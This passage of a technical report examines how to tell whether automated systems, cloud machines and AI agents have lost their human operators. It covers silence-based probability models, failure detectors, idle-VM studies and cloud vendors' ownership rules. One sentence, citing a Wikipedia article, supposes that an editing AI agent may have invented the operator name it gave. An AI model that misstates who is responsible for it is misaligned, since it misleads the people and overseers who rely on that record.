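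| Every five years (λ = 0.2) | 99% | 99% | 95% | 67% | 7.2 years |

A year of silence makes it almost certain that a system with monthly attention has lost its operator, but it is very weak evidence of this for a system that someone touches every five years. A detector therefore has to compare the silence with the usual gap between operator visits to that system. A single 90-day limit would flag the weekly system too late and all the others far too early.

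For the slowest system, even the 95 per cent figure overstates what the silence contributes. If 5 per cent of operators leave each year, a detector with no activity records would estimate a 95.1 per cent chance that the operator is still there after one year. Knowing that the operator has been silent throughout lowers the estimate to 94.6 per cent. After five years, the estimates are 78 per cent without the records and 67 per cent with them. Most of the doubt about whether the operator is still there comes from the time elapsed rather than the silence.

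The table also shows why "wait for three missed interventions" would be a poor general rule. The weekly system reaches even odds after about seven average gaps, but the five-yearly system reaches them after fewer than one and a half, because an operator has much more time to disappear in five years than in a week.

The results for slow systems depend heavily on μ, the rate at which operators leave. Five per cent a year implies an average stay of twenty years, which might suit a company but is optimistic for an employee or a hobbyist. If operators stay for four years on average, the chance that the operator is still there after five silent years drops from 67 per cent to 17. For the monthly system, the chance is close to zero after a silent year in either case, so with fast systems it matters most to know how often people touch them.

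### Where the model breaks down

A new system has no history to show whether it needs attention monthly or once in five years. If half of new systems are of each kind and μ is still 0.05, the chance that the operator is still there after one silent year is 94 per cent. A silent year is nearly conclusive evidence of abandonment in a monthly system, but such a system very rarely produces one, because its operator would have to disappear almost at once. A new system that has been silent for a year is therefore almost certainly of the kind that seldom needs attention. Even if nine new systems in ten need monthly attention, the chance that the operator is still there is 91 per cent. With that same mix, it falls to 41 per cent if operators leave after two years on average, so silence in new systems can't always be ignored.

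Schmittlein and colleagues deal with unknown rates by assuming that both rates vary across customers according to gamma distributions, which they estimate from the whole customer base. The estimate for a new customer starts from the typical pattern and changes with each purchase. A company could do the same for its scheduled jobs without a list of jobs known to be abandoned. But it would need enough similar jobs, and agents that came into use this year have short histories.

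Interventions also come in clusters. An owner might overhaul her system every January, making twelve edits in one week and none for the rest of the year. Because she averages one edit a month, the formula gives a 0.4 per cent chance that she is still there after eleven quiet months, even though that silence is normal for her. Counting the week's edits as one visit raises the figure to 93 per cent. Repairs cluster too, so counting each one separately would make an operator look far more attentive than she normally is.

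An operator who visits only once a year is still predictable if the visit always falls in January. Silence from February to December is then almost no evidence that she has left, but a missed January visit is strong evidence. If she skips one January in ten for no particular reason, and μ is again 0.05, the chance that she is still there is 95 per cent just before the appointment, 66 per cent after one missed January and 14 per cent after two. The random model predicts a smooth decline instead of these steps, so it underestimates the chance in autumn and overestimates it in the February after a missed visit. A detector that uses the schedule can do much better by waiting for the appointment.

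Keepalive tools make the calculation useless if a detector mistakes their commits for human actions. A dummy commit every 50 days looks like the work of an operator who visits seven times a year and has never been away for long. As long as the tool kept running, the formula would give a chance of about 99 per cent that the operator was still there, even if she had died years ago.

Finally, the model treats an operator as fully present until she leaves, but many people lose interest gradually and visit less often before they stop. Lengthening gaps between visits may be a warning, but the gaps also lengthen when an operator has fixed the last of the bugs.

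### Slow or dead

Computer scientists have long studied a version of this problem. When several computers work together over a network and one stops answering, the system has to determine whether that computer has crashed or is just slow. A program that does this is called a failure detector. If there is no upper limit on how long a message can take, no wait is long enough to tell which has happened.

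Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, accepted that failure detectors make mistakes and worked out which mistakes a group of computers could tolerate. They separated completeness, which requires the detector to eventually suspect crashed machines, from accuracy, which limits its suspicion of working ones. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting every machine or accurate by suspecting none. The two properties correspond loosely to a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate. They proved that computers can still reach agreement with a detector that makes infinitely many mistakes, provided the mistakes are of a limited kind and most of the machines keep working.

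Their approach depends on the detector correcting its mistakes. If a suspected machine sends a message, the detector stops suspecting it, and in one of their algorithms it also waits longer for that machine next time. An inactivity limit could work the same way. It might start at 60 days and double whenever an owner switched a job back on. A quarterly job would be shut off by mistake once and an annual job three times, and after that the limit would be long enough for each. An abandoned job would stay off because nobody would restart it. The drawback is a slower response later. If the owner of the annual job then disappeared, the detector would wait 480 days to act. Users in the Power Automate thread disagreed about how Microsoft treated a flow that its owner had switched back on. One believed this restarted the clock, while another said Microsoft disabled the flow again as little as a week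 later. If so, Microsoft was ignoring the best evidence it had that the flow was not abandoned.

*The φ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes a later design that gives a level of suspicion, φ, instead of a yes-or-no answer. φ is calculated from the recent gaps between a machine's messages and rises as the current silence lengthens. It is the negative base-10 logarithm of the chance that a working machine would stay silent this long, so that chance is one in ten at φ = 1 and one in a thousand at φ = 3. Each program chooses its own threshold, so one can send a lightweight query at a low φ while another waits for a high φ before doing anything drastic.

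If operators intervene at random, φ is λt divided by 2.3. After a silent year it is 5.2 for the monthly system and 0.09 for the five-yearly one, and the difference again comes entirely from how often their operators intervene. But φ doesn't take into account how rarely operators disappear. The monthly system reaches φ = 2 after 140 days, and only one gap in a hundred would last longer than that while the operator was present. Yet the silence formula, with μ at 0.05, gives a 70 per cent chance that the operator is still there. An administrator who read φ = 2 as "99 per cent certain to be abandoned" would be wrong most of the time.

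The comparison with computers has a more basic limit. A failure detector watches machines that send heartbeats on purpose and at short intervals, so it soon has hundreds of gaps to learn from. A system that somebody touches every five years produces only two gaps in a decade, and its operator never promised to touch it at all. One user in the Power Automate thread suggested a similar signal for people, in which Microsoft would ask about an inactive flow and its owner would tick a box to confirm that she still wanted it. The user was willing to do this every 90 days. A missing answer would then be much stronger evidence of abandonment than ordinary silence, provided the owner hadn't automated her replies.

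## Evidence that a system is still in use

An administrator who finds little in the record of human actions can look for signs that somebody or something still uses the system. Companies with large clouds have studied these signs for about a decade, because unused machines cost them money. Nearly all the machines in their studies are virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. An employee can create one in minutes, often without seeing a bill, so she has little reason to delete it when her project ends.

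### How hard a machine works

A machine's use of processor, memory and network capacity is the easiest evidence to measure, but it can mislead. A virus scan can make an unused machine look busy, and a standby server can look idle although it is still needed. Light work also barely registers. *A Supervised Learning Model for Identifying Inactive VMs* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a programmer slowly editing source code.

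Researchers measured 200 virtual machines in a company data centre for five working days. About 80 per cent used less than 10 per cent of their processor capacity and less than 20 per cent of their memory. A rule that flagged every machine below those levels would have flagged some that were in use, as the researchers found when they looked into individual cases.

### Following the connections

Pleco, a tool built by Shen and colleagues, instead checks what depends on a machine. It applies to machines the method of garbage collection, which many programming languages use to free memory. A garbage collector starts from the data a program is using, follows every reference to other data, and frees whatever it can't reach.

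Pleco's map of the cloud begins at an artificial point, the root, which stands for all human users and all software outside the cloud. Each dependency is an "edge" from the user of a service to the machine that provides it. A small program inside each machine collects the evidence, including logins, network traces, log files, and configuration files that name other machines. To interpret these files, Pleco needs a "knowledge module" for each type of application, a set of rules that specify, for example, where a particular database program keeps its settings.

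Pleco then grades each edge from 0 (inactive) to 3 (very probably active). A user's login yesterday gets a high grade, and a login session that has been idle for over a week gets a lower one. Each organisation has to tune these grades, because a gap in activity that is normal in one may be abnormal in another.

An invented company with six machines might have this map:

| Edge | Evidence | Grade |
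|---|---|---|
| Customers → web shop | Visits today | 3 |
| Web shop → order database | The shop's configuration names the database, and the two are exchanging data | 3 |
| Staff → wiki | A few logins this week | 2 |
| Staff → test server | A login session, idle for over a week | 1 |
| Test server → test database | The server's configuration names the database, and the two are exchanging data | 3 |
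| Staff → old mail server | Nothing since last year | 0 |

Pleco first removes the edges graded 0. This disconnects the old mail server from the root, so Pleco flags it with high confidence. Removing the edges graded 1 cuts off the test server and the test database, which get medium-confidence flags. Removing the edges graded 2 cuts off the wiki, which gets a low-confidence flag. The web shop and its database are still connected, so Pleco classifies them as productive.

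The test database is flagged even though its own edge has the top grade. Two machines may exchange data all day without serving anyone, and a tool that only counted connections would miss this.

A dependency map suits unattended automation better than an inactivity limit does. The main server's configuration names its standby even if the standby has never served a customer, and an annual job's configuration can be read at any time of year. But without a module for the application, Pleco misses such dependencies and may flag a machine that people need.

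To reduce these mistakes, Shen and colleagues added a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about resource use that a computer learns from examples. Pleco ignores the tree when the map classifies a machine as productive, so low resource use alone never leads to a flag. If the map classifies a machine as unproductive and the tree gives a probability above 80 per cent that this is correct, Pleco raises its confidence by one level. If the tree instead gives a probability above 80 per cent that the machine is active, Pleco lowers its confidence by one level, or removes the flag if confidence was already low.

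### Pleco's trial and its owners

Shen and colleagues tried Pleco on 51 machines in a private cloud at IBM's research division. The machines' eight owners said which ones did productive work. In their final answers, they said that 18 did not.

| Pleco's verdict | Machines | Still in use | Not in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, high confidence | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Flag, medium confidence | 18 | 6 | 12 |
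| Productive | 26 | 26 | 0 |

Pleco flagged all 18 unproductive machines and 7 of the 33 that were in use. That is a detection rate of 100 per cent, a false-positive rate of 21 per cent and a precision of 72 per cent. An administrator who acted only on the high-confidence flags would have made one mistake in seven, but would have found only a third of the unproductive machines. (The paper's summary says that Pleco did best on both precision and detection at high confidence, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.)

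The decision tree on its own was precise but missed many unproductive machines, because background programs kept them busy. The map on its own found every unproductive machine but raised more false alarms.

The trial was also an easy test. Shen and colleagues note that this research cloud had no disaster-recovery servers and fewer background programs than a company's production cloud. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how often Pleco would flag a standby server, and 51 machines are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely.

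The owners' answers also needed checking. Although the owners were reachable and wanted to help, they at first mislabelled 9 of the 51 machines. They called 8 unproductive machines productive and 1 productive machine unproductive, so nearly all their errors favoured keeping machines. They corrected themselves over several rounds, helped by Pleco's display of what was running on each machine.

If Shen and colleagues had scored Pleco against the owners' first answers, only 10 or 11 of its 25 flags would have counted as correct, a precision of 40 to 44 per cent instead of 72. The final answers are probably better because the owners had seen the evidence by then, but they are also less independent because that evidence came from Pleco.

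Garbo, a simpler tool that Cohen and Bremler-Barr presented in 2015, has a person choose the starting points. In the version with public code, natict's *Garbo*, the user lists the "core resources" of each application in Amazon's cloud. Garbo marks everything connected to them and reports the rest as unused, without deleting anything. The list can protect an idle machine that no automatic test would recognise as important. But if the user forgets an application, Garbo may report everything that only that application uses. Entries also stay on the list after the person who wrote them has left the company.

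### Judging a machine by its purpose

Kim and colleagues first looked for one sign of use that would work everywhere. They compared 27 measurements, including processor load, logins and network connections, with users' reports of whether 70 machines were active. No measurement had a correlation above 0.5 with those reports.

The users' explanation was that a machine for large-scale data analysis works its processor hard when it is in use, while a programmer's machine may do little computing but gets frequent logins during the day. When Kim and colleagues sorted the machines by purpose, they found strong correlations with being in use, including 0.97 for the number of network connections on analysis machines and 0.91 for daytime login hours on development machines. But dividing 70 machines among five purposes made the groups small, and with 27 measurements to choose from, some high correlations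 could have arisen by chance, so the method needed a test on other machines.

Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2017) turned this finding into iCSI, a system for IBM's private clouds. Every four hours, a script lists a machine's running programs, logins, connections and resource use. iCSI then classifies the machine in four steps.

It starts with a strict rule that classifies a machine as inactive only if it meets all four conditions: no reboot in six months, no login in three months, no significant program running, and no connection to an outside machine or application during the observation period. A program is significant if it belongs to one of 25 classes of user software, such as databases and web servers, rather than to the operating system's own upkeep. In the sample of 70, the rule identified only 5 to 7 per cent of the inactive machines.

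For the rest, iCSI infers each machine's purpose from the programs on it. A database suggests storage, but it may also be part of a website under development, so iCSI can assign a machine several purposes with different weights.

The third step is a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples where to draw the line between active and inactive machines. It uses different evidence for each purpose:

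| Purpose | Main evidence of use |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | Processor and memory use, open network ports, connections |
| Running and deploying software | Number of significant programs, their resource use, connections |
| Development | Logins, daytime login hours, remote sessions, editing and compiling |
| Storage and backup | Storage programs, network traffic, memory use, connections |
| Other | Daytime logins, commands for maintaining software |

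The classifier outputs 1 (active) or 0 (inactive) for each likely purpose, and iCSI takes the weighted average. If a machine is 70 per cent storage and 30 per cent development, and only the storage test outputs 1, the result is 0.7. iCSI treats anything above 0.5 as active.

Finally, iCSI checks the network connections of every machine it has classed as inactive, and reclassifies a machine as active if it is connected to an active one. This helps most with clusters, in which the controlling machine shows clear signs of use but the machines it controls show few.

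Kim and colleagues tested iCSI on 750 other machines over four weeks and asked the roughly 200 owners which were in use. iCSI misclassified 47 in-use machines as inactive, down from 69 before the network check. These mistakes are called "false negatives" in the papers, where being in use is the positive result, but they are false positives in this report.

The total number of flags iCSI raised is less clear. According to the papers, iCSI identified 472 machines as active and 278 as inactive. Taken literally, this means 278 flags, 47 of them wrong, and a precision of 83 per cent. But the papers also report that iCSI recognised 90 per cent of the machines in use, which fits better if 472 is the number of machines the owners said were in use, since 47 is 10 per cent of 472. In that case, iCSI raised about 225 flags with a precision of 79 per cent, and found 64 per cent of the inactive machines.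 The false-positive rate is 10 or 11 per cent either way.

The papers' "90% accuracy" is the share of machines in use that iCSI recognised. Of all machines, in use or not, it classified slightly more than 80 per cent correctly.

### Machines without connections

Kim and colleagues also ran Pleco and Garbo on the same 750 machines. Pleco wrongly flagged 115 machines that were in use and Garbo flagged 127, each roughly a quarter of the total in use. Pleco's rate is close to the 21 per cent in its own small trial. Kim and colleagues made a rival tool, but two of them, Zeng and Young, had also worked on Pleco.

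The difference arises mainly because many useful machines have no outside connections. This was true of 142 of the 472 active machines, or about 30 per cent. Some held important files, and others held a website's server, database and code together. A map of dependencies does little to keep such machines from being mistaken for abandoned ones unless somebody logs in to them or puts them on a list, and iCSI's own network check can't prevent this either.

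iCSI has weak points of its own where unattended automation is concerned. For development machines and for the "other" group, most of its evidence is a person's presence. A scheduled job on a machine with no recognisable purpose ends up in the last row of the table, where a lack of logins counts against it as it would under an inactivity limit.

The script's four-hour interval can also cause it to miss short jobs, because a list of running programs shows only what is running when the list is made. If the script runs at midnight, 4 a.m., 8 a.m. and so on, a ten-minute job that starts at 2 a.m. can run on all 28 nights of the study without ever appearing in the list.

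A detector that adds up many weak signs still needs signs that fit the machine. *HERO vs. Zombie* (Elinav, Moshinky et al., 2021) describes a tool that scores machines on seven tests, including processor use, network traffic, time since the last reboot, outdated software, and names such as "temp" or "test". In a laboratory with simulated workloads, the tool found 36 per cent of the unneeded machines and wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the working ones. Adjusting the weights of the tests changed these rates to 45 and 14 per cent. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the laboratory had only 33 machines and the stated split of 8 unneeded and 25 working ones doesn't produce these percentages (a split of 11 and 22 would).

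### Detectors that learn without examples

Asking hundreds of owners about their machines is slow, so newer detectors are designed to work without their answers. *Optimizing IT FinOps and Sustainability through Unsupervised Workload Characterization* (Yang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM method that learns from unlabelled measurements. It uses about thirty days of data on processor, memory, network and disk use from thousands of machines, and sorts the hours into four groups by similarity. The group with the lowest typical values on most measures is classed as inactive and the other three as active.

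A machine is "non-productive" if it has spent all of the last seven days in the inactive group, "constantly productive" if it has been active throughout, and "alternating" if it has switched between the two. Of the machines, 35.6 per cent were non-productive, 37.2 per cent were constantly productive and 27.2 per cent were alternating.

Only 1.1 per cent of the same machines counted as non-productive under fixed thresholds like those cloud providers use. Under Amazon's rule, for example, a machine is idle if its average processor use is below 2 per cent and its average network traffic is below 5 megabytes over seven days. Yang and colleagues conclude that such thresholds are too conservative and miss many non-productive machines.

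That may be true, but the two percentages can't show it, because Yang and colleagues had no record of which machines were in use. They call 35.6 per cent reasonable because earlier studies estimated that over 30 per cent of data-centre machines do no productive work. Picking 35.6 per cent of the machines at random would match those estimates just as well.

A small check with owners is more informative. Yang and colleagues asked about 41 of the machines that the method had flagged:

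| Owners' response | Machines |
|---|---|
| Began to decommission the machine | 9 |
| Changed the machine's size | 4 |
| Said the machine was necessary | 18 |
| No outcome reported | 10 |

The four resized machines had looked inactive because they were too large for their work. Together with the 18 necessary machines, they bring the number still doing work that somebody wanted to at least 22 of the 41. Four of the 18 were running tests, for instance of software patches. Precision would be at most 46 per cent, if all ten unreported machines were useless, and 22 per cent if none were.

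The Pleco trial showed that owners are biased judges of whether their machines are needed. Owners in that trial first defended 14 or 15 of the flagged machines and later gave up 8 of them. If the owners of these 18 machines were mistaken as often, about half of the 18 might be dispensable. The owners of 14 of the 18 were considering merging them with other machines, though the work would then continue elsewhere.

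### A monthly job in a seven-day window

Yang and colleagues also look for schedules, which should help protect automation that runs at fixed times. For each alternating machine, the method calculates how often it was inactive at each hour of the day or on each day of the week. One machine became active about once a day and was inactive more than 90 per cent of the time between ten at night and seven in the morning. The method therefore suggested switching it off during those hours, a less drastic step than deleting it.

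The search for schedules detects only daily and weekly patterns, and it runs after the seven-day test. Suppose a machine does nothing except prepare invoices for an hour on the first of each month. Yang and colleagues expect the method to run once a week. In a year of 52 weekly checks, 12 windows would include an invoice run, and in the other 40 the machine would count as non-productive. The method does not search non-productive machines for schedules. In the 12 weeks when the machine counts as alternating, the daily search makes no suggestion, because it ignores machines that become active less than once a week.

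A longer window would remove the first problem, but recognising a schedule takes at least two runs, and preferably more:

| A short job runs | Chance that a seven-day window includes a run | Record needed to be sure of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | 2 days |
| Every week | 100% | 14 days |
| Every month | 23% | 62 days |
| Every quarter | 8% | 184 days |
| Every year | 2% | 2 years |

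A detector could keep two years of data, but it would react slowly. If it never flags a machine active within the past year, a machine that became useless yesterday will go unflagged for another twelve months. Reading the job's schedule from its crontab entry avoids the choice between a long history and a quick reaction.

### Later detectors

The seven-day window has remained in use through several generations of tools. According to *CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on sizing cloud machines, Microsoft's Azure Advisor and Amazon's Compute Optimizer still base their recommendations on fixed windows of past data and give engineers no way to correct them.

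*Unsupervised Detection of Long-Term Idle Periods in Large-Scale On-Premises Server Fleets* (Javed, Yang and Shahid, 2026) uses at least 90 days of records to measure how much each machine's resource use varies within a day, because idle machines tend to be steady. A first model sorts days into idle, ambiguous and non-idle. A second model smooths out brief changes, based on the assumption that a machine's state usually lasts. On 102 machines not used in training, smoothing reduced the average number of state changes per machine from 129 to 12.

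The method classed 40.7 per cent of all machine-days as idle, about five times the 8.6 per cent classed as idle by a rule with fixed limits. The study had no record of which machines were in use, so these figures do not support the paper's claim that the method finds underused machines about five times more effectively.

Javed and colleagues tested whether their method detects a busy machine by adding artificial activity to a tenth of the idle periods. The method reclassified 98.3 per cent of these periods as non-idle. This is reassuring about sudden bursts of work, but it can't show whether the quiet machines were useless. One machine that the paper presents as a success was quiet for six months, but a standby server could also be quiet for that long.

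Smoothing is a particular risk for infrequent jobs because it stops a single unusual day from breaking up a long idle period, and a monthly job produces just such a day. According to the paper, the method may also miss seasonal patterns and dependencies over several weeks, and may class bursts of less than an hour as idle. A machine under a perfectly steady load could also look idle, since the method measures variation rather than the amount of work.

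### What people did with the flags

*A Semi-supervised Learning Based Method for Identifying Idle Virtual Machines* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese company that manages machines for schools, government bodies and businesses. The detector reached a precision of 95 per cent in tests. But the engineers who labelled the examples had judged them by resource use alone, and a program generated much of the test data from those examples. The figure therefore shows that the detector reproduces the engineers' judgements well, not that the machines it flags are really out of use.

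In one live run, the method checked nearly 3,000 machines, and staff followed up the 133 whose estimated probability of being idle was above 95 per cent. They acted on 71.5 per cent of these, which the paper presents as strong evidence that the method works. In most of these cases, however, staff reduced the machine's resources. They shut down or reclaimed only 8.9 per cent of the 133, about a dozen machines. They left 12 per cent alone for reasons that resource data couldn't show. Some machines were new, some needed spare capacity for sudden demand, and some ran software whose licence depended on the machine's size. For the remaining 16.5 per cent, nobody confirmed whether any action was needed.

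Whether a flag is right depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Most of the 133 machines had more capacity than they needed, but the evidence supported removing about one in eleven.

Yu and colleagues took two precautions that designers of other detectors could copy. Their detector skips long public holidays such as China's National Day, when offices are empty and useful machines stand idle. It also discards data gaps that affect a large share of machines at the same time, for example 60 per cent, since the likely cause is an upgrade of the monitoring system.

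Other rules in the same system can wrongly flag unattended machines. The system classifies a Windows machine as inactive and recommends shutting it down after a week without keyboard or mouse input. It recommends reclaiming a machine that has been off for more than a month, although the owner of an annual job may have switched it off until January to save money.

### Used machines without an operator

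Even a perfect detector of use would not detect that a system has lost its operator. The dead trader's agent from the beginning of this report exchanges data with a blockchain every day. Pleco's root includes outside software as well as people, so the agent's machine would be firmly connected to it. The newsletter whose publisher has died would also count as in use because its readers still open it. An uncorrected error in a system without an operator can do more harm when more people use the system.

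Disuse doesn't prove that an operator has gone, either. The job that compiles an unread report has an owner, who may not know that its readers have lost interest. Every unproductive machine in the Pleco and iCSI studies had an owner who could still switch it off, because the researchers learned which machines were unproductive by asking their owners. The studies therefore include hardly any machines with lost operators, and their detection rates can't be applied to finding such machines.

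Disuse may still make abandonment more likely, since people presumably stop looking after systems that nobody uses. The size of any such effect is unknown because none of these studies recorded both whether a machine was in use and whether it still had an operator.

Evidence of use helps most in deciding what to do about a system once its operator is in doubt. Elinav and colleagues describe machines that belonged to former employees and still run because the current staff have forgotten what the machines are for and are afraid to break something. A dependency map can show the staff which teams would notice if such a machine stopped, and the staff can then ask those teams who looks after it.

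The machines that the studies leave unresolved are the most interesting here. Yang and colleagues report no outcome for 10 of their 41 machines, and Yu and colleagues attribute their 22 unconfirmed cases to unspecified problems with users. Some of these machines may have had no owner left to answer, but neither group reports how many.

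## Evidence that someone is still responsible for a system

An administrator who doubts that a system still has an operator needs evidence about people rather than machines. She can check who is recorded as the owner, what, if anything, the operator declared in advance, whether anyone repairs the system when it breaks, and whether the owner is still active elsewhere.

### Google's two rules

Companies that use Google's cloud divide their work into projects, each with its own machines, data and owners. Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* gives the current rules of the tool that Melnyk and Inamov announced in 2021. Google proposes deleting a project if its usage has been low for 30 days and nobody has used an OAuth token in it for 180 days. (An OAuth token lets a program act on an account without the account's password.) Google proposes assigning a new owner if usage is high but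 every owner has been inactive on the project for 90 days or has left the company.

Suppose five familiar systems each have their own project, and the first two rank as high usage:

| Project | Usage | Owner | Google's proposal | Operator lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly sales job | High | Has not opened it for three years | New owner | No |
| Dead trader's agent | High | Dead | New owner | Yes |
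| Annual archive, checked in August | Low, no tokens | Waiting for January | Delete | No |
| Shell project, token used last month | Low | Has no reason to open it | None | No |
| Test environment that its owner has given up | Low, no tokens | On other work | Delete | Yes |

The sales job and the trader's agent get the same proposal because both have a busy project and an inactive owner. Google counts an owner as active if her account is enabled and there was "some activity" under the project, but it doesn't specify which actions qualify. The analyst who reads her sales figures in a spreadsheet outside the project may therefore count as inactive. In the repair model, an owner whose pipeline breaks every two years on average has an 88 per cent chance of not touching it for three months, so most satisfied owners of such pipelines would fail the test at any given check.

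Google's documentation is also inconsistent about the period. The field that counts active owners covers the observation period, which is 30 days unless the company chooses a longer one. Over 30 days, the same owner has a 96 per cent chance of being inactive. The field counts only people with the owner role, so it leaves out a colleague who maintains the project every week with fewer permissions.

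The proposal to delete depends mainly on what counts as low usage. It has no separate condition about owners, although their activity is among the measurements Google uses to rank projects. For companies with more than 50 projects, Google compares each project with all the others and classes it as unattended if it falls "within 10%" of usage activity, which apparently means the lowest tenth.

A relative limit like this always selects some projects. In a company with 1,000 projects, about 100 are in the lowest tenth even if every project has an attentive operator. If 20 of the 1,000 are abandoned, at least 80 of those 100 are not. Recent use of a token may spare some of the 80, but not projects that use no tokens. After the lowest 100 are deleted, 90 of the remaining 900 form the new lowest tenth. The limit can also miss abandoned projects. If 300 are abandoned, the first round misses at least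 200 of them.

Google sets fixed limits for smaller companies. A project has low usage only if it averages fewer than 100 calls a day to Google's services, uses no service except logging, and scores zero on every other measurement. Those measurements include stored data, so if Google applies the rule literally, a single stored file should prevent a flag. This should produce few false positives, but it would miss an abandoned project that contains old customer records, which is a more serious security risk than an empty one.

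The 180-day condition looks like a partial answer to Melnyk and Inamov's puzzle of the shell project, which has little activity by design because it only holds a login token. The condition protects the shell if the token is an OAuth token and some program uses it at least once every 180 days. A token used only for an annual tax filing would go unused for too long. In that case somebody can dismiss the proposal, and Google stops showing it for that project. The dismissal shows that a person looked at the project and decided to keep it, but like other evidence it becomes less reliable over time, since that person may leave the company a year later.

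### Microsoft's ownerless agents

Microsoft's controls identify ownerless agents from the ownership record alone. When Microsoft announced the controls in August 2025, it planned to let administrators list the agents of departed creators, and block or delete some of them, from late August or September. The option to assign a new owner was due in October. In the first weeks, an administrator who found a useful ownerless agent could therefore stop it or leave it as it was, but could not use these controls to assign it to a colleague.

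An agent is just as useful after its creator leaves the company, and departures are common. If 15 per cent of a company's staff leave each year and nobody updates the records, then after three years the records for 39 per cent of its agents will name creators who have left, even if their colleagues still want all of those agents.

Microsoft's usage figures can help tell these cases apart, but they are better suited to agents that people talk to. Microsoft counts someone as an active user when they send an agent a prompt and receive a response, and it measures running time from the start of a user's request. An agent that updates customer records on a schedule may therefore have no active users, even if a whole department depends on those records. If its creator has also left, the agent will look abandoned.

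Administrators can now assign a new owner to an agent built with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio, two of Microsoft's tools for making agents. According to Microsoft, the new owner can edit and delete the agent and open any files that the previous owner uploaded. The previous owner loses all access, including read access. This is what a company needs when an agent's creator has died, but a creator who is on parental leave will return to find herself locked out of an agent she still considers hers.

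Reassigning an agent also removes it from the ownerless list before the new owner has learned what it does. An administrator in a hurry could clear the list by putting her own name on 200 agents, which would complete the records without anyone learning more about the agents.

Outside a company's own directory, even the name given for an agent's operator may be wrong. *TomWikiAssist*, an article by The Wikipedian, describes an AI agent that edited Wikipedia and volunteered its operator's full name. The article points out that such an agent might have made the name up.

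### Intentions declared in advance

Operators could prevent many false positives by recording, when they start a system, its purpose, its schedule, how long it should run, and which team to contact. A team is a better contact than one person because it usually still exists after a member resigns.

Argonne National Laboratory built a similar tool for its Magellan research cloud. *Poncho* (Devoid, Desai and Hochstein, 2013) presents it as a channel between the people who run a cloud and the people who use it. It was meant to reduce disruption from maintenance and help administrators free capacity when the cloud was full. Users attach notes, called annotations, to their machines. Kim and colleagues list "reboot when", "terminate when" and "snapshot on terminate" as examples. With "terminate when", a user can permit administrators to shut down a machine after a set number of hours. With "snapshot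 on terminate", a user can request a saved copy of the machine before it is shut down.

These annotations record what administrators may do to a machine, which is often more useful than knowing how busy it is. A note that nobody may terminate a standby server protects it from a hasty clean-up, even if it is idle all year. Poncho's early users seem to have found the effort worthwhile. Argonne National Laboratory reported that one of the cloud's largest users was using the tool to formalise previously informal arrangements. But a laboratory's heaviest users have more reason to write annotations than an employee who starts one small job and forgets it.

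Kim and colleagues also identify the main weakness, which is that users must annotate every new machine and update the annotations whenever its purpose changes. People who forget about a machine will also forget its annotations. A "keep running" note stays in place after its author dies, just as a crontab entry does.

An end date makes a declaration more informative because, like the tick-box that a Power Automate user suggested, it prompts the operator to make a decision. If she declares in January that an agent should run until June, renewing the declaration in June is new evidence that she is still there. If she doesn't renew it, she has either lost track of the date or left.

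Some rules set an inactivity limit but let owners declare their intentions. Miraheze, which hosts wikis (websites that their readers can edit), starts its dormancy process after a wiki has had no activity for 60 days. Its *Dormancy Policy* lets owners apply for an exemption if their wiki naturally gets few edits or changes only with the seasons. A wiki about an annual festival can therefore stay open through the months without edits if somebody knows about the rule and applies in time.

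Operators can also declare that they are leaving. Enterprisey (2024), a volunteer who built tools for Wikipedia, announced a departure that April, told readers to consider the projects "unmaintained", and named two people who could maintain one group of them. This is strong evidence that the original operator has stopped, but the projects are abandoned only if nobody else takes responsibility. *Adoption request for ftools*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, describes another volunteer who disabled his tools, archived the code and turned off his bots when he retired. Other editors missed the bots, but he had left none running unsupervised.

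### Alerts for jobs that fail to report

An ordinary failure alert works only if the job detects a problem. A monitor that checks for regular signals can also catch a job that never starts. The sales job might send a signal to the monitor whenever it finishes. If no signal has arrived by half past two, the monitor messages the analyst, and if she doesn't respond within a day, it messages her team.

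The monitor's settings show that somebody once intended to watch the job, because that person set a deadline and named a recipient. The settings provide evidence about the present only when the alert goes off. If the message bounces, the address no longer works. If someone acknowledges the alert, that person is still paying attention, and if they then fix the job or switch it off, they are acting as its operator.

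Automation that is meant to run unattended should do well on this test even if nobody has logged in for years, because its operator only needs to respond when something goes wrong. The test fails if the alerts go to a shared mailbox that everyone ignores, or if the monitor has produced so many false alarms that people have stopped reading them. A company can check in advance whether people still read its alerts by sending each recipient a test alert once a year. A missing reply would justify a phone call, but it wouldn't show that the operator has gone.

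### Faults that nobody repairs

A fault gives an attentive operator a reason to act, so a month in which it stays unrepaired is much more informative about whether anyone is still responsible for the system than a month of smooth running.

Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs, of which 50 are abandoned. If the jobs run well and need a repair only every two years, a month without human contact raises the estimated share of abandoned jobs among the untouched ones from 5 to just 5.2 per cent. Now suppose instead that every job develops a fault, and that 90 per cent of operators repair it within a month. After that month, 95 jobs with an operator are still broken, along with all 50 abandoned jobs. About a third of the broken jobs are then abandoned. The result depends heavily on how reliably operators repair that kind of fault:

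| Operators who repair the fault within a month | Share of the still-broken jobs that are abandoned |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that the most useful faults to look for are easy to notice, easy to fix and likely to cause serious problems if ignored. A failed payroll job that nobody has repaired by the next morning would be a reason to start making calls, whereas an empty column in a report that nobody reads may go unrepaired for years even if someone is responsible for the system.

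Changes on a hosting platform can create such a test for many systems at once. Toolforge, which hosts volunteers' tools for Wikipedia and its sister projects, retired an old job scheduler called Grid Engine, so maintainers had to move their tools to a newer system. One of these tools was Yapperbot, which sends notices inviting Wikipedia editors to comment on discussions. According to Wikipedia's core bots page, its operator "has vanished since 2020". The bot apparently kept working without him for more than a year, and its activity log would have looked normal during that time. It stopped when nobody moved it to the new system, and another user asked on Wikimedia Phabricator whether the operator was still around and whether the bot needed adoption.

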